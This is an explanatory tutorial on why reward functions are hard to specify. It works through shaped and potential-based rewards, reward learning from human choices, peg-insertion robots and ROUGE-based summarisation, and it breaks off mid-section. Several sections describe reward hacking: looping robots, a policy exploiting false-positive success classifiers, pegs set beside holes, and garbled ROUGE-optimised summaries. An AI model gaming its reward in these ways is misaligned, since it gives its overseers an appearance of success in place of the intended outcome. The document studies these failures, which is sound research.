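# Why reward functions are hard to specify, and how they are learned from demonstrations, corrections and preferences

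## What is a reward function, and what makes one wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Board games and video games come with one built in, as a win or a points total. Most other tasks do not, so somebody has to write a reward function by hand or fit one to evidence of what people want, such as recordings of someone doing the task, corrections to what the system did, or judgements that one result is better than another. Either way, the system learns to produce what scores well, which is useful only to the extent that high scores correspond to the outcome its designers wanted.

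A robot in a corridor of five squares is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The robot starts on the first square and has to reach the fifth. At each step it moves one square forward or back, except that from the first square it can only move forward. It loses 1 point for every step except the step into the fifth square, which earns 100 points and ends the run. (The example is slightly adapted from Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.)

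The robot's *state* is the square it stands on, and its *action* is the move it makes. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, in general a probability for each action in each state. One sequence of states and actions, such as a single run down the corridor, is a *trajectory*. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

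Here $R$ is the reward function and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ (no discounting), a robot that walks straight to the goal has a return of −1 −1 −1 +100 = 97. A robot that steps back once needs two more steps and gets 95. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The full description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines it as consisting of the states, the actions, the discount factor, the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving to each next state, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A robot can discover how the corridor works by moving about in it, but it can discover the reward that way only if someone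 has supplied one.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

Without the penalty of 1 point per step, the corridor has a *sparse reward*, which is 100 when the task is done and zero otherwise. Sparse rewards are easy to state but slow to learn from, because the robot has no information about which moves are better until it first reaches the fifth square. A robot that picks its moves at random takes 16 steps on average to cross this corridor, but the average grows with the square of the length, so a corridor a thousand steps long would take about a million.

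The usual remedy is a *shaped reward*, which adds terms that reward partial progress. Suppose the designer keeps the 1-point penalty for each step and adds 3 points for every forward move that stops short of the goal. Those moves now earn 2 points, and moves back still lose 1. A robot that walks straight to the goal earns 106 points and then stops earning, while a robot that moves back and forth between the first two squares gains 1 point per round trip indefinitely. After 107 round trips, the second robot has the higher return.

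This happened in practice when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that in their first experiments they rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give another example, a football-playing robot that is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the rewards for scoring.

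### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The designer of the corridor wants the robot to arrive, but training maximises the total points. The reward that training optimises is called the *proxy reward*, to distinguish it from what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing or harming the intended goal. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course.

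Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a mathematical definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

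so that a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement and is a loss. Their illustration is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy pays only for the attic, the pair is hackable: cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values those plans at 1 and 2. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom and merely omits the kitchen, no two cleaning plans come out in opposite orders, and the omission is harmless.

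This proxy is harmless as long as the robot's plans are fixed, but not if the robot can act at random some of the time. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores lower on the proxy, at 0.9, but higher for the owner, at 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them ranks all policies as equal.

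That result is strong partly because the definition is strict. A reward fails if any harmful "improvement" exists, even one that training would never find, and nearly every reward anyone could write fails this test (the paper calls its definitions conservative). *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a test that applies to a particular trained policy. It counts the policy as reward hacking if its true return is lower than that of a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. In the corridor, the base policy could be a robot that moves at random. That robot takes 16 steps on average, so its true return averages 85. The shuttling robot loses a true point at every step, and its return is far lower. This test requires someone to choose the base policy and to measure the true return, and a way to measure the true return is often what was missing in the first place.

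### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

For shaped rewards there is an exact account of which additions are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

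$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, Klassen sets the potentials at 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the first four squares and 9 for the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, a move forward among the first four squares earns a bonus of 3, as before, but a move back loses 3, so a round trip gains nothing from the shaping and still incurs the penalty for two steps. The direct walk returns 106 and the walk with one step back returns 104, compared with 97 and 95 without shaping. Both returns rise by 9, so the gap is still 2.

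The reason is a sum that collapses. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each state in the middle appears twice with opposite signs. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, the second step subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on down the line, until only the two ends are left. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the trajectory gets longer. What remains, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the robot started, and nothing it does afterwards can alter it. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and whichever policy was best is still best. (The second best is still second best too, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under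 the original.) Runs that stop after finitely many steps need some care, since the first term then survives. Setting the potential to zero at every end state removes it; with no discounting, as in the corridor, it is enough that all end states have the same potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition not of this form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the task. The forward bonus in the corridor is not of this form, and neither is a reward equal to the potential itself at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on robot locomotion, contrasts rewarding the potential itself with rewarding improvement in it. In the corridor, a robot rewarded for the potential itself would receive 6 and 9 points in turn for pacing between the third and fourth squares.

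The theorem doesn't specify which potential to choose. A good one approximates the best return obtainable from each state. If it matched that return exactly, the best move from any square would have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse move would have a negative one, so the robot would need to look only one step ahead. One experiment in the 1999 paper used a grid where moves succeeded with probability 0.8. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

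Different reward functions can therefore make the same behaviour best. Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a potential-based term. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies however the environment behaves, so any useful measure of the distance between two rewards has to ignore these differences. Rewards that are not equivalent can still happen to share an optimal policy. With the faulty bonus of 3 points for each forward move and a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, endless shuttling is worth about 51 and the direct walk about 103, so the robot heads for the goal just as it would under the original reward. At $\gamma = 0.999$, shuttling is worth about 501 and the direct walk about 106, so it shuttles forever. An observer who saw the robot only at $\gamma = 0.99$ would have no sign that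 its reward was wrong.

### From people's choices to a reward

If nobody can write the reward down, the alternative is to infer it from what people do, and this takes an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want. Most of the methods for learning rewards share one, the *choice model*. A person faces a set of options $C$, each leading to some behaviour with total reward $r(c)$, and picks option $c$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(c))$:

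$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that many kinds of human feedback fit this formula once the options are specified. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced, and because nobody lists these, the designer may get the set wrong.

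With two options the formula reduces to the *Bradley-Terry model*:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the person chooses A 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. The same formula also follows from a model of noisy perception. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the person perceives each reward with a random error added and picks whichever option then looks better. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ gives the exact probability of choosing A. Researchers first used models of this family to study how people tell perceptual stimuli apart and how they choose between means of transport.

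Learning a reward means using the model in reverse, to infer from a person's choices which rewards would make those choices likely. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally plausible beforehand. One scores A at 2 and B at 1, and the other scores A at 1 and B at 2. If the person picks A, the first candidate becomes 73% likely with $\beta = 1$ and 99% likely with $\beta = 5$. How much we can infer from a single choice therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which the designer has usually assumed.

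The formula uses only the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 therefore give the same predicted choices as 2 and 1, and in the corridor the shaped returns of 106 and 104 give the same predicted choices as 97 and 95. Doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ also leaves the predictions unchanged. Zeng and colleagues therefore note that a set of comparisons generally has no unique best-fitting reward, though fixing the reward of one reference option can make the best fit unique.

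Two more terms belong to the standard equipment. A *reward model* is a learned function, usually a neural network, that outputs the reward; for a chatbot it typically takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. A *KL penalty* is a charge for moving the trained policy $\pi$ away from its starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, so that training maximises

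$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

where $y$ is an output and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the charge. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems that train language models on human feedback use such a penalty, chiefly to hold off over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

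Supplying a reward can be difficult for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The goal may be clear but hard to measure, as when a robot has to determine from camera images whether a peg has gone into its hole. People may be able to judge a result, such as a summary of an article, but not write down what makes it good. Or the system may be able to influence the signal that scores it, as when a product is trained on user reactions that it can sway.

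## Why is it hard to write a reward for a robot that inserts a peg?

Putting a peg into a hole is a standard test for robots, and many industrial jobs, such as plugging in a connector, are versions of it. The goal is clear, since anyone standing beside the robot can see whether the peg is in, but measuring it is hard. Training needs a numerical reward at every step, and a computer has to calculate it from the robot's sensor readings.

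### Distance to the hole, or a bare signal of success

One obvious reward is minus the distance from the tip of the peg to the bottom of the hole. To calculate it, software needs the *pose* (position and orientation) of both the peg and the socket, which a robot arm doesn't measure directly. Software can calculate where the hand is from the arm's dimensions and its joint angles, which encoders in the joints measure. If the hand holds the peg rigidly, software can also calculate where the tip is. Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, point out that this fails for a flexible plug, because joint encoders don't measure bending. The hand can be in the right place while the plug is bent against the rim. The calculated distance is also wrong if the peg slips in the grip or somebody moves the socket.

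An error of a millimetre in the socket's position can make insertion fail. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) tested a simple hand-written controller that moved a connector towards a given socket position. It inserted a D-Sub connector (a multi-pin computer plug) in all 25 attempts when the position was right, and in 11 of 25 when the position was off by 1 mm. A reward calculated from the wrong position would train the robot to aim for the same wrong spot.

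Even when the robot knows the exact poses, a reward based on distance to the goal can favor the wrong position. If a socket 20 mm deep stands on a table, a peg whose tip is at the opening is 20 mm from the goal. A peg standing on the table beside the socket, level with the bottom of the hole and 15 mm to one side, is 15 mm from the goal and so earns more reward. To get from there to the opening, the robot has to lift the peg and lose reward on the way. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) had this problem in their first experiments for *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*. With a plain distance reward, the learner quickly settled on the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening.

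The other obvious choice is a sparse reward, given only when the insertion is complete. The robot then gets nothing for a peg that is merely beside the socket, but it will hardly ever earn the reward through random movements. Some device or person also still has to determine whether the peg is in.

### A reward in two stages

The 2017 paper includes a shaped reward that leads the peg to the opening first and then down the hole. Write $x$ for the position of the tip, $o$ for the opening, $g$ for the goal at the bottom, and $D$ for the distance between $o$ and $g$. Leaving out some weights, the reward is

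$$c_g = \min(\lVert g - x\rVert,\, D), \qquad c_o = \begin{cases}\lVert o - x\rVert & \text{if } \lVert g - x\rVert \ge D\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$r = \min\big(1, \max(0, -\alpha \log(\beta(c_o + c_g)))\big) - 1$$

When the tip is farther from the goal than the opening is, the formula adds the tip's distance to the opening and the full depth of the hole. When the tip is closer, the formula uses only its distance to the goal. The logarithm and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ convert this total distance into a reward between −1 and 0. In the 20 mm socket, a tip 30 mm above the opening has a total distance of 50 mm. The total shrinks to 20 mm at the opening, 10 mm halfway down and 0 mm at the bottom, so the reward never decreases on the way in.

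The formula still gives the wrong result for the peg on the table. The peg's tip is 15 mm from the goal, less than the hole's depth of 20 mm, so the formula counts it as inside the hole and gives it a total of 15, better than the 20 for a peg at the opening. The full formula can correct this because it multiplies the error in each direction by a separate weight. If sideways errors count double, the 15 mm becomes 30 and the peg no longer counts as inside. Its total becomes 56, the depth of 20 plus a weighted distance of 36 from the opening, which is far worse than the total for a peg at the opening.

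The weights have to suit the particular plug and socket. Vecerik and colleagues warned that the weights need very careful tuning if the robot is to learn the intended task, and that the two stages "must be balanced out in a delicate manner." The theorem of Ng and colleagues on safe shaping doesn't help here, because it covers only rewards for getting closer, and this reward depends on how close the peg is.

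Instead, the researchers kept the sparse reward and showed the robot how to do the task. For each task, a person guided a robot arm by the wrist through 100 demonstrations, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. The researchers loaded these into the learner's store of past experience before training began. Each demonstration is rewarded only at its last step. As the learner trains repeatedly on the stored steps, the value of that last step spreads back to the movements that led to it. In four simulated insertion tasks, the learner with demonstrations did nearly as well with the sparse reward as with the shaped one. In one of these tasks, a single demonstration was enough. On a real robot inserting a plastic clip, the sparse reward with demonstrations worked better than the shaped reward without them, though the comparison is based on two runs.

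Demonstrations helped the robot find the reward, but the researchers still had to measure success. On the real robot, they gave the system the socket's position, fixed the clip rigidly to the gripper, and calculated from the joint angles whether the prongs had reached their targets.

### Detecting success with a camera

Vecerik and colleagues removed most of these conveniences in their 2018 experiments. One task used a round peg with a clearance of 0.5 mm, and the other used a flexible clip with two prongs. Before every attempt, a motorised mount turned the socket, moving the opening by 2 to 4 cm. The system had no record of the opening's position.

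The researchers computed the reward from images taken by a camera in the robot's hand. They trained a neural network on images from a few minutes of remote-controlled movement to estimate the probability that the part was inserted. The robot received a reward of 1 when that probability exceeded 88%, and 0 otherwise. Because this reward is sparse, demonstrations again had to guide the early learning. In under half an hour, a person recorded 20 to 30 successful insertions and as many deliberate failures, such as inserting only one prong of the clip. The policy learned to imitate the successes, and the part of the learner that estimates future reward learned to tell successes from failures.

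Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or 20 minutes of robot movement, but took 1.5 to 2.5 hours in total because of the time needed to reset the equipment and update the networks. The abstract's figure of under 10 minutes fits the results for a socket that stayed still. The success rate after 6,000 steps was 97% for the peg and 77% for the clip. After 30,000 steps, which took about eight hours, the rate for the clip reached 98%. A policy that only copied the demonstrations succeeded about 40% of the time on the clip, so the camera-based reward helped a good deal. With the socket fixed, the trained robot inserted the clip in about 3.2 seconds, compared with 7.3 for the human demonstrator.

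However, the policy occasionally learned to hack the reward by exploiting false positives, images that the network wrongly classified as insertions. This happened even though the researchers had set the threshold at 88% to make such errors rare. They suspected that a design shortcut was the cause. To save training time, they had given the policy visual input from an internal layer of the same network that produced the reward, so the input contained detailed information about what triggered a positive.

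They added a second network and required both to agree:

$$r_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_1(x_t) > 0.88 \text{ and } p_2(x_t) > 0.88\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the camera image and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities. The policy had access only to the first network's internal layer. According to the paper, this stopped the exploitation and further reduced false positives.

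Requiring two networks to agree that an attempt has succeeded can make false rewards much rarer. In an invented example, an attempt lasts up to 40 steps, and one false positive is enough to earn the reward. If a network misclassifies 1% of failure images, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false reward in 40 steps is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%. If two networks with independent errors must both be wrong on the same image, the chance drops to 0.4%. Networks trained on the same images will share some of their errors, so the real gain is smaller. Training also pushes the policy towards images that the networks misclassify, so errors become more common.

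### Where real robots get the signal now

Much recent work on real robots builds on SERL, a software suite from 2024, and its successor HIL-SERL. SERL trains on a mixture of demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. HIL-SERL adds a person who watches the training and takes over by remote control when the robot gets stuck. These interventions are also evidence about what the person wants, and using them that way is a form of learning from corrections. The reward in this work is usually still sparse and comes from an image classifier.

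False positives are still a problem too. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, credit the HIL-SERL researchers with observing that a classifier with 95% precision after offline training can still make many errors once the robot starts to learn. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, and it depends on how common successes are. Suppose a classifier recognises every success and has 95% precision on a test set in which half the images show one. It then reports about 5% of failures as successes. If only one image in a hundred shows a success early in training, the classifier reports about five false successes for each real one, and its precision drops to 16%.

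The usual way to fix the classifier's errors, according to Zhao and colleagues, is to collect more images with a random policy and add hand-written rules, which takes a lot of labour. They instead had the operator correct the errors with a foot pedal during training, and retrained the classifier whenever new corrections came in. Their robots learned eight tasks this way, including inserting a USB plug. It is hard to tell how much the retraining contributed, because their ablation experiments removed parts of the learning objective but did not change the classifier.

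*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does without a classifier. A person labels whether each attempt succeeded, and those labels provide the reward. Automatic rules based on a single recorded demonstration replace the human who intervenes. If the robot strays too far from the recorded path, the system moves it back, and if it gets stuck near the socket, the system replays part of the recording. After eight minutes of training, the robot inserted a power plug and a USB plug in 50 of 50 attempts each. In the same time, SERL with 20 demonstrations succeeded in 0 of 50 attempts with the power plug and 20 of 50 with the USB plug, which suggests that learning from a sparse reward can be slow with demonstrations alone. The socket and the starting position did not vary in these tests.

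An electrical connector provides a more direct signal. Schoettler and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when a USB plug made a working connection and 0 otherwise, and they report that the robot could learn from this alone. They describe it as the exact true reward for connecting a cable, and many factories can already measure it. However, they could detect the connection automatically for only one of their three connectors, the USB plug, and a plain peg in a plain hole has no current to measure. A newer option is for a pretrained vision-language model to estimate progress from camera images.

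### A hand-written reward in a simulator

A simulator removes the measurement problem because it already stores the pose of every part. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained insertion policies entirely in simulation with a hand-written reward, then ran them on a real robot without further training. Their tightest holes had a clearance of 0.02 mm. Finding a reward that worked still took some care.

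They compared their own reward with a *keypoint reward* from earlier work on simulated assembly, to which they added a term for rotation. It takes four points along the peg, measures how far each is from where it should end up, and rewards a small average. If the peg is already at the right angle, this average is simply the straight-line distance to the goal,

$$\bar d = \sqrt{d_{xy}^2 + d_z^2}$$

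where $d_{xy}$ is the horizontal error and $d_z$ the vertical one. Lowering the peg raises this reward wherever the peg happens to be. During training, Ma and colleagues saw the result that the table example suggests. When a policy failed to enter a tight hole, it put the peg down beside the hole, with its reference point close to the final height. They present this as a case of reward hacking, and it happened although the simulator had every position exactly right.

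Their own reward scores the horizontal error, the vertical error and the rotation error $d_R$ separately. Each passes through a function that is largest at zero error and falls off on both sides:

$$r_i(d_i) = \frac{1}{e^{k_i d_i} + b_i + e^{-k_i d_i}}$$

The reward for vertical progress is then multiplied by two *gates*, $m_{xy}$ and $m_R$, which shrink it when the peg is out of line:

$$r = w_{xy}\, r_{xy} + w_R\, r_R + w_z\, m_{xy}\, m_R\, r_z + \text{bonuses} - \text{penalties}$$

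$$m_{xy} = e^{-\kappa d_{xy}}, \qquad m_R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d_R < \epsilon_R\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bonuses are for reaching three insertion depths while aligned, and the penalties discourage large or abrupt movements.

For example, a gate could be $m_{xy} = e^{-2d}$, where $d$ is the peg's horizontal distance from the centre of the hole in millimetres. The gate is 1 when the peg is directly over the hole and 0.018 when it is 2 mm off. A robot that presses the peg down on the rim 2 mm from the centre therefore earns less than 2% of the vertical reward, so moving down earns little until the peg is lined up.

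The gate in the paper is far gentler. With the published setting of $\kappa = 100$ per metre, it is still 0.82 at 2 mm and falls to 0.22 at 15 mm, so it mainly affects pegs that are well off to the side. With the settings published for a hexagonal peg, and ignoring rotation, bonuses and penalties, the peg on the table beside the 20 mm socket would earn 1.38 per step without the gate, more than the 1.24 for a peg at the opening. The gate reduces the reward for the peg on the table to 0.73 and leaves the reward at the opening unchanged.

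Ma and colleagues tested the rewards on a hexagonal hole with a clearance of 0.1 mm, with three training runs for each. They also tried the keypoint reward with a two-stage curriculum, which first sets the target 20 mm above the bottom of the hole and then moves it to the bottom. The table gives the success rates at the end of training, for policies with and without force sensors in the fingertips.

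| Reward | With force sensing | Without force sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoint reward | near zero | 0% |
| Keypoint reward with two-stage curriculum | 96.5% | 45.9% |
| Gated reward | 98.2% | 70.8% |

With force sensing, the curriculum and the gated reward differ by less than two points, which is weak evidence of a real difference with only three runs each. Without force sensing, the gated reward performs much better. It also spares the designer from planning a curriculum.

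The policies also worked on real parts. One trained only on the simulated hexagonal hole succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts across eight other tasks, with parts including USB plugs, power connectors and a gear. Since the reward is needed only during training, the real robot never had to calculate it. A robot that kept learning outside the simulator would again need a way to measure success.

People still supplied a lot by hand. Before the real robot could insert anything, someone had to guide it to the hole to record the hole's pose. The recorded pose need not be exact, because the policy can adjust its motion using the forces on the fingertips. With errors of up to 3 mm added to the recorded position of a hexagonal hole, the policy with force sensing succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts, while one without it succeeded in 31. The policy also starts with the peg already in the gripper. The reward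 has sixteen numerical settings in the published example, not counting the thresholds that define the bonuses.

### What tuning a reward by hand costs

Reward settings of this kind tend to come from trial and error. Schoettler and colleagues wrote one for their connectors with a term for distance, a term for closeness and a penalty for pressing down, weighted at 100, 0.002 and 0.1 respectively. They then reversed the sign of the force term after insertion, so that pressing down earned a reward, because this improved learning. For comparison, they also tried a reward based on how closely the camera image matched a picture of the finished insertion, which took almost no design work. The better of their two learning algorithms did about as well with the picture as with the hand-tuned reward. It inserted both the D-Sub plug and a harder industrial connector in every attempt when the socket position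 was exact. In these runs, however, the learned policy only adjusted the movements of the hand-written controller, so the system still depended on knowing where the socket was.

Tuning a reward takes longer as the task gets longer. In *"What, not how"*, Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues (2020) gave a robot a loose peg with a star-shaped tip to pick up, turn the right way round and insert. Their shaped reward averaged separate rewards for the skills involved and for the insertion itself. The learner got as far as reaching for the peg and pushing it close to the hole, then stopped improving, both in simulation and on the real robot. The researchers accepted that some shaped reward might work, but estimated that finding it could take several experiments, each lasting days or weeks.

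They got further with the same rewards by making each skill a separate practice task instead of averaging the rewards, and they kept a sparse reward for the insertion. The robot could then use a skill only when it helped. None of the rewards was for turning the peg, but the robot worked out ways to do it. It first inserted the peg after about 5,000 attempts, or nearly five days. After about 21 days it succeeded in 85% of attempts when the peg started the right way round and in 73% when it had to be turned.

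## Can a formula score a summary?

People agree less about what makes a summary good than about whether a peg is in its hole. They can judge a summary but can't write down exactly what makes it good, so this goal is harder to turn into a reward. A good summary covers the important points of its source, contains nothing false, is short and reads well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave their labellers (people paid to judge the outputs) a list of six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers also warned in the instructions that there were no hard and fast rules for weighing one quality against another, and that labellers would learn to do this through practice.

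The qualities have to be weighed because they conflict. Dropping a detail makes a summary shorter but less complete. Merging two sentences takes less space than copying them whole, but risks changing their meaning. Stiennon and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a Reddit post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary gave the general picture but stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

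### Counting shared words

The traditional way to score a summary automatically is ROUGE, a family of formulas that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. ROUGE compares the summary with a *reference*, a summary of the same text that a person has written, and counts the *n-grams* (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that the two have in common. If $m$ is the number of shared n-grams, then

$$P = \frac{m}{\text{n-grams in the summary}}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

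Precision $P$ falls when the summary contains extra words, and recall $R$ falls when it leaves out words from the reference. The usual score, $F$, balances the two. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference is "The council voted to close the library. Residents protested outside." The table scores three invented summaries against it. Each has ten words, like the reference, so its $P$, $R$ and $F$ are equal.

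| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors decided to shut the library. Local people demonstrated outside. | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| The council voted to keep the library. Residents protested outside. | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| The library voted to close the council. Residents protested outside. | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Only the first summary is true, and it has by far the lowest score on every version of ROUGE. It shares four words with the reference ("to", "the", "library" and "outside") and one word pair. The second summary reverses the council's decision but differs from the reference in only one word in ten. The third is nonsense, but its ROUGE-1 score is perfect because it uses exactly the same words as the reference.

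### What happened when ROUGE was the reward

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a neural network to summarise news on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a reference summary. One version learned only to imitate the references, word by word. A second version started from the first and continued training with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, it wrote one summary by sampling words from its predicted probabilities and another by always taking the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was the higher of the two, and less probable if it was the lower. A third version combined this objective with imitation.

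For 100 test articles, the researchers then had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. ROUGE scores in the table are multiplied by 100, as is customary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
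| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE scores had the worst ratings. Its most common fault was short, broken sentences towards the end. A summary of an article on Formula 1 included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, while the imitation version's summary of the same article scored 41.58. Fragments like these can add a few more matching words, and ROUGE doesn't measure grammar. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

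Adding imitation back in fixed the readability, because imitation favours text that resembles human writing, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point. But nobody rated the summaries for truth. In the same Formula 1 example, the combined version's summary included the claim that Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is not in the article.

Another approach was to add more formulas. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), Pasunuru and Bansal gave extra weight to important words and added a reward from a classifier that estimates whether one text follows logically from another. People found the resulting summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier system. Both new rewards still needed a reference summary for each article.

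### A reward learned from 2,500 ratings

ROUGE became popular because it ranks summarisation *systems* reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles. Errors on individual summaries tend to cancel out in the average. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores of individual summaries to determine which of several summaries of the same article is better.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings. It used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with four machine-written summaries and one reference summary for each article. Five people had rated the overall quality of each summary on a scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation). The paper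 defined a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two of the five for that article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L classed as good, 39% were good by this definition, and it missed 57% of the good ones.

They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model to give the better-rated of two summaries the higher score. The model takes the article and the summary as input, so it needs no reference summary. On articles held out from training, its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, and 56% of the summaries it picked out as good were actually good. This is a large improvement on ROUGE, but a policy trained with this model would still learn from many incorrect scores.

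The cleanest test of the new reward used a system that first selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them. Böhm and colleagues trained the selecting part once with ROUGE and once with the learned reward. Three people rated the results for 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.75 with ROUGE and 2.20 with the learned reward, although the ROUGE-L score fell from 38.5 to 37.5. The difference in ratings was statistically significant despite the small sample. Neither reward trained the rephrasing part, and the summaries still contained false statements. One article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to his opponent Mayweather.

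### Models that learned to copy

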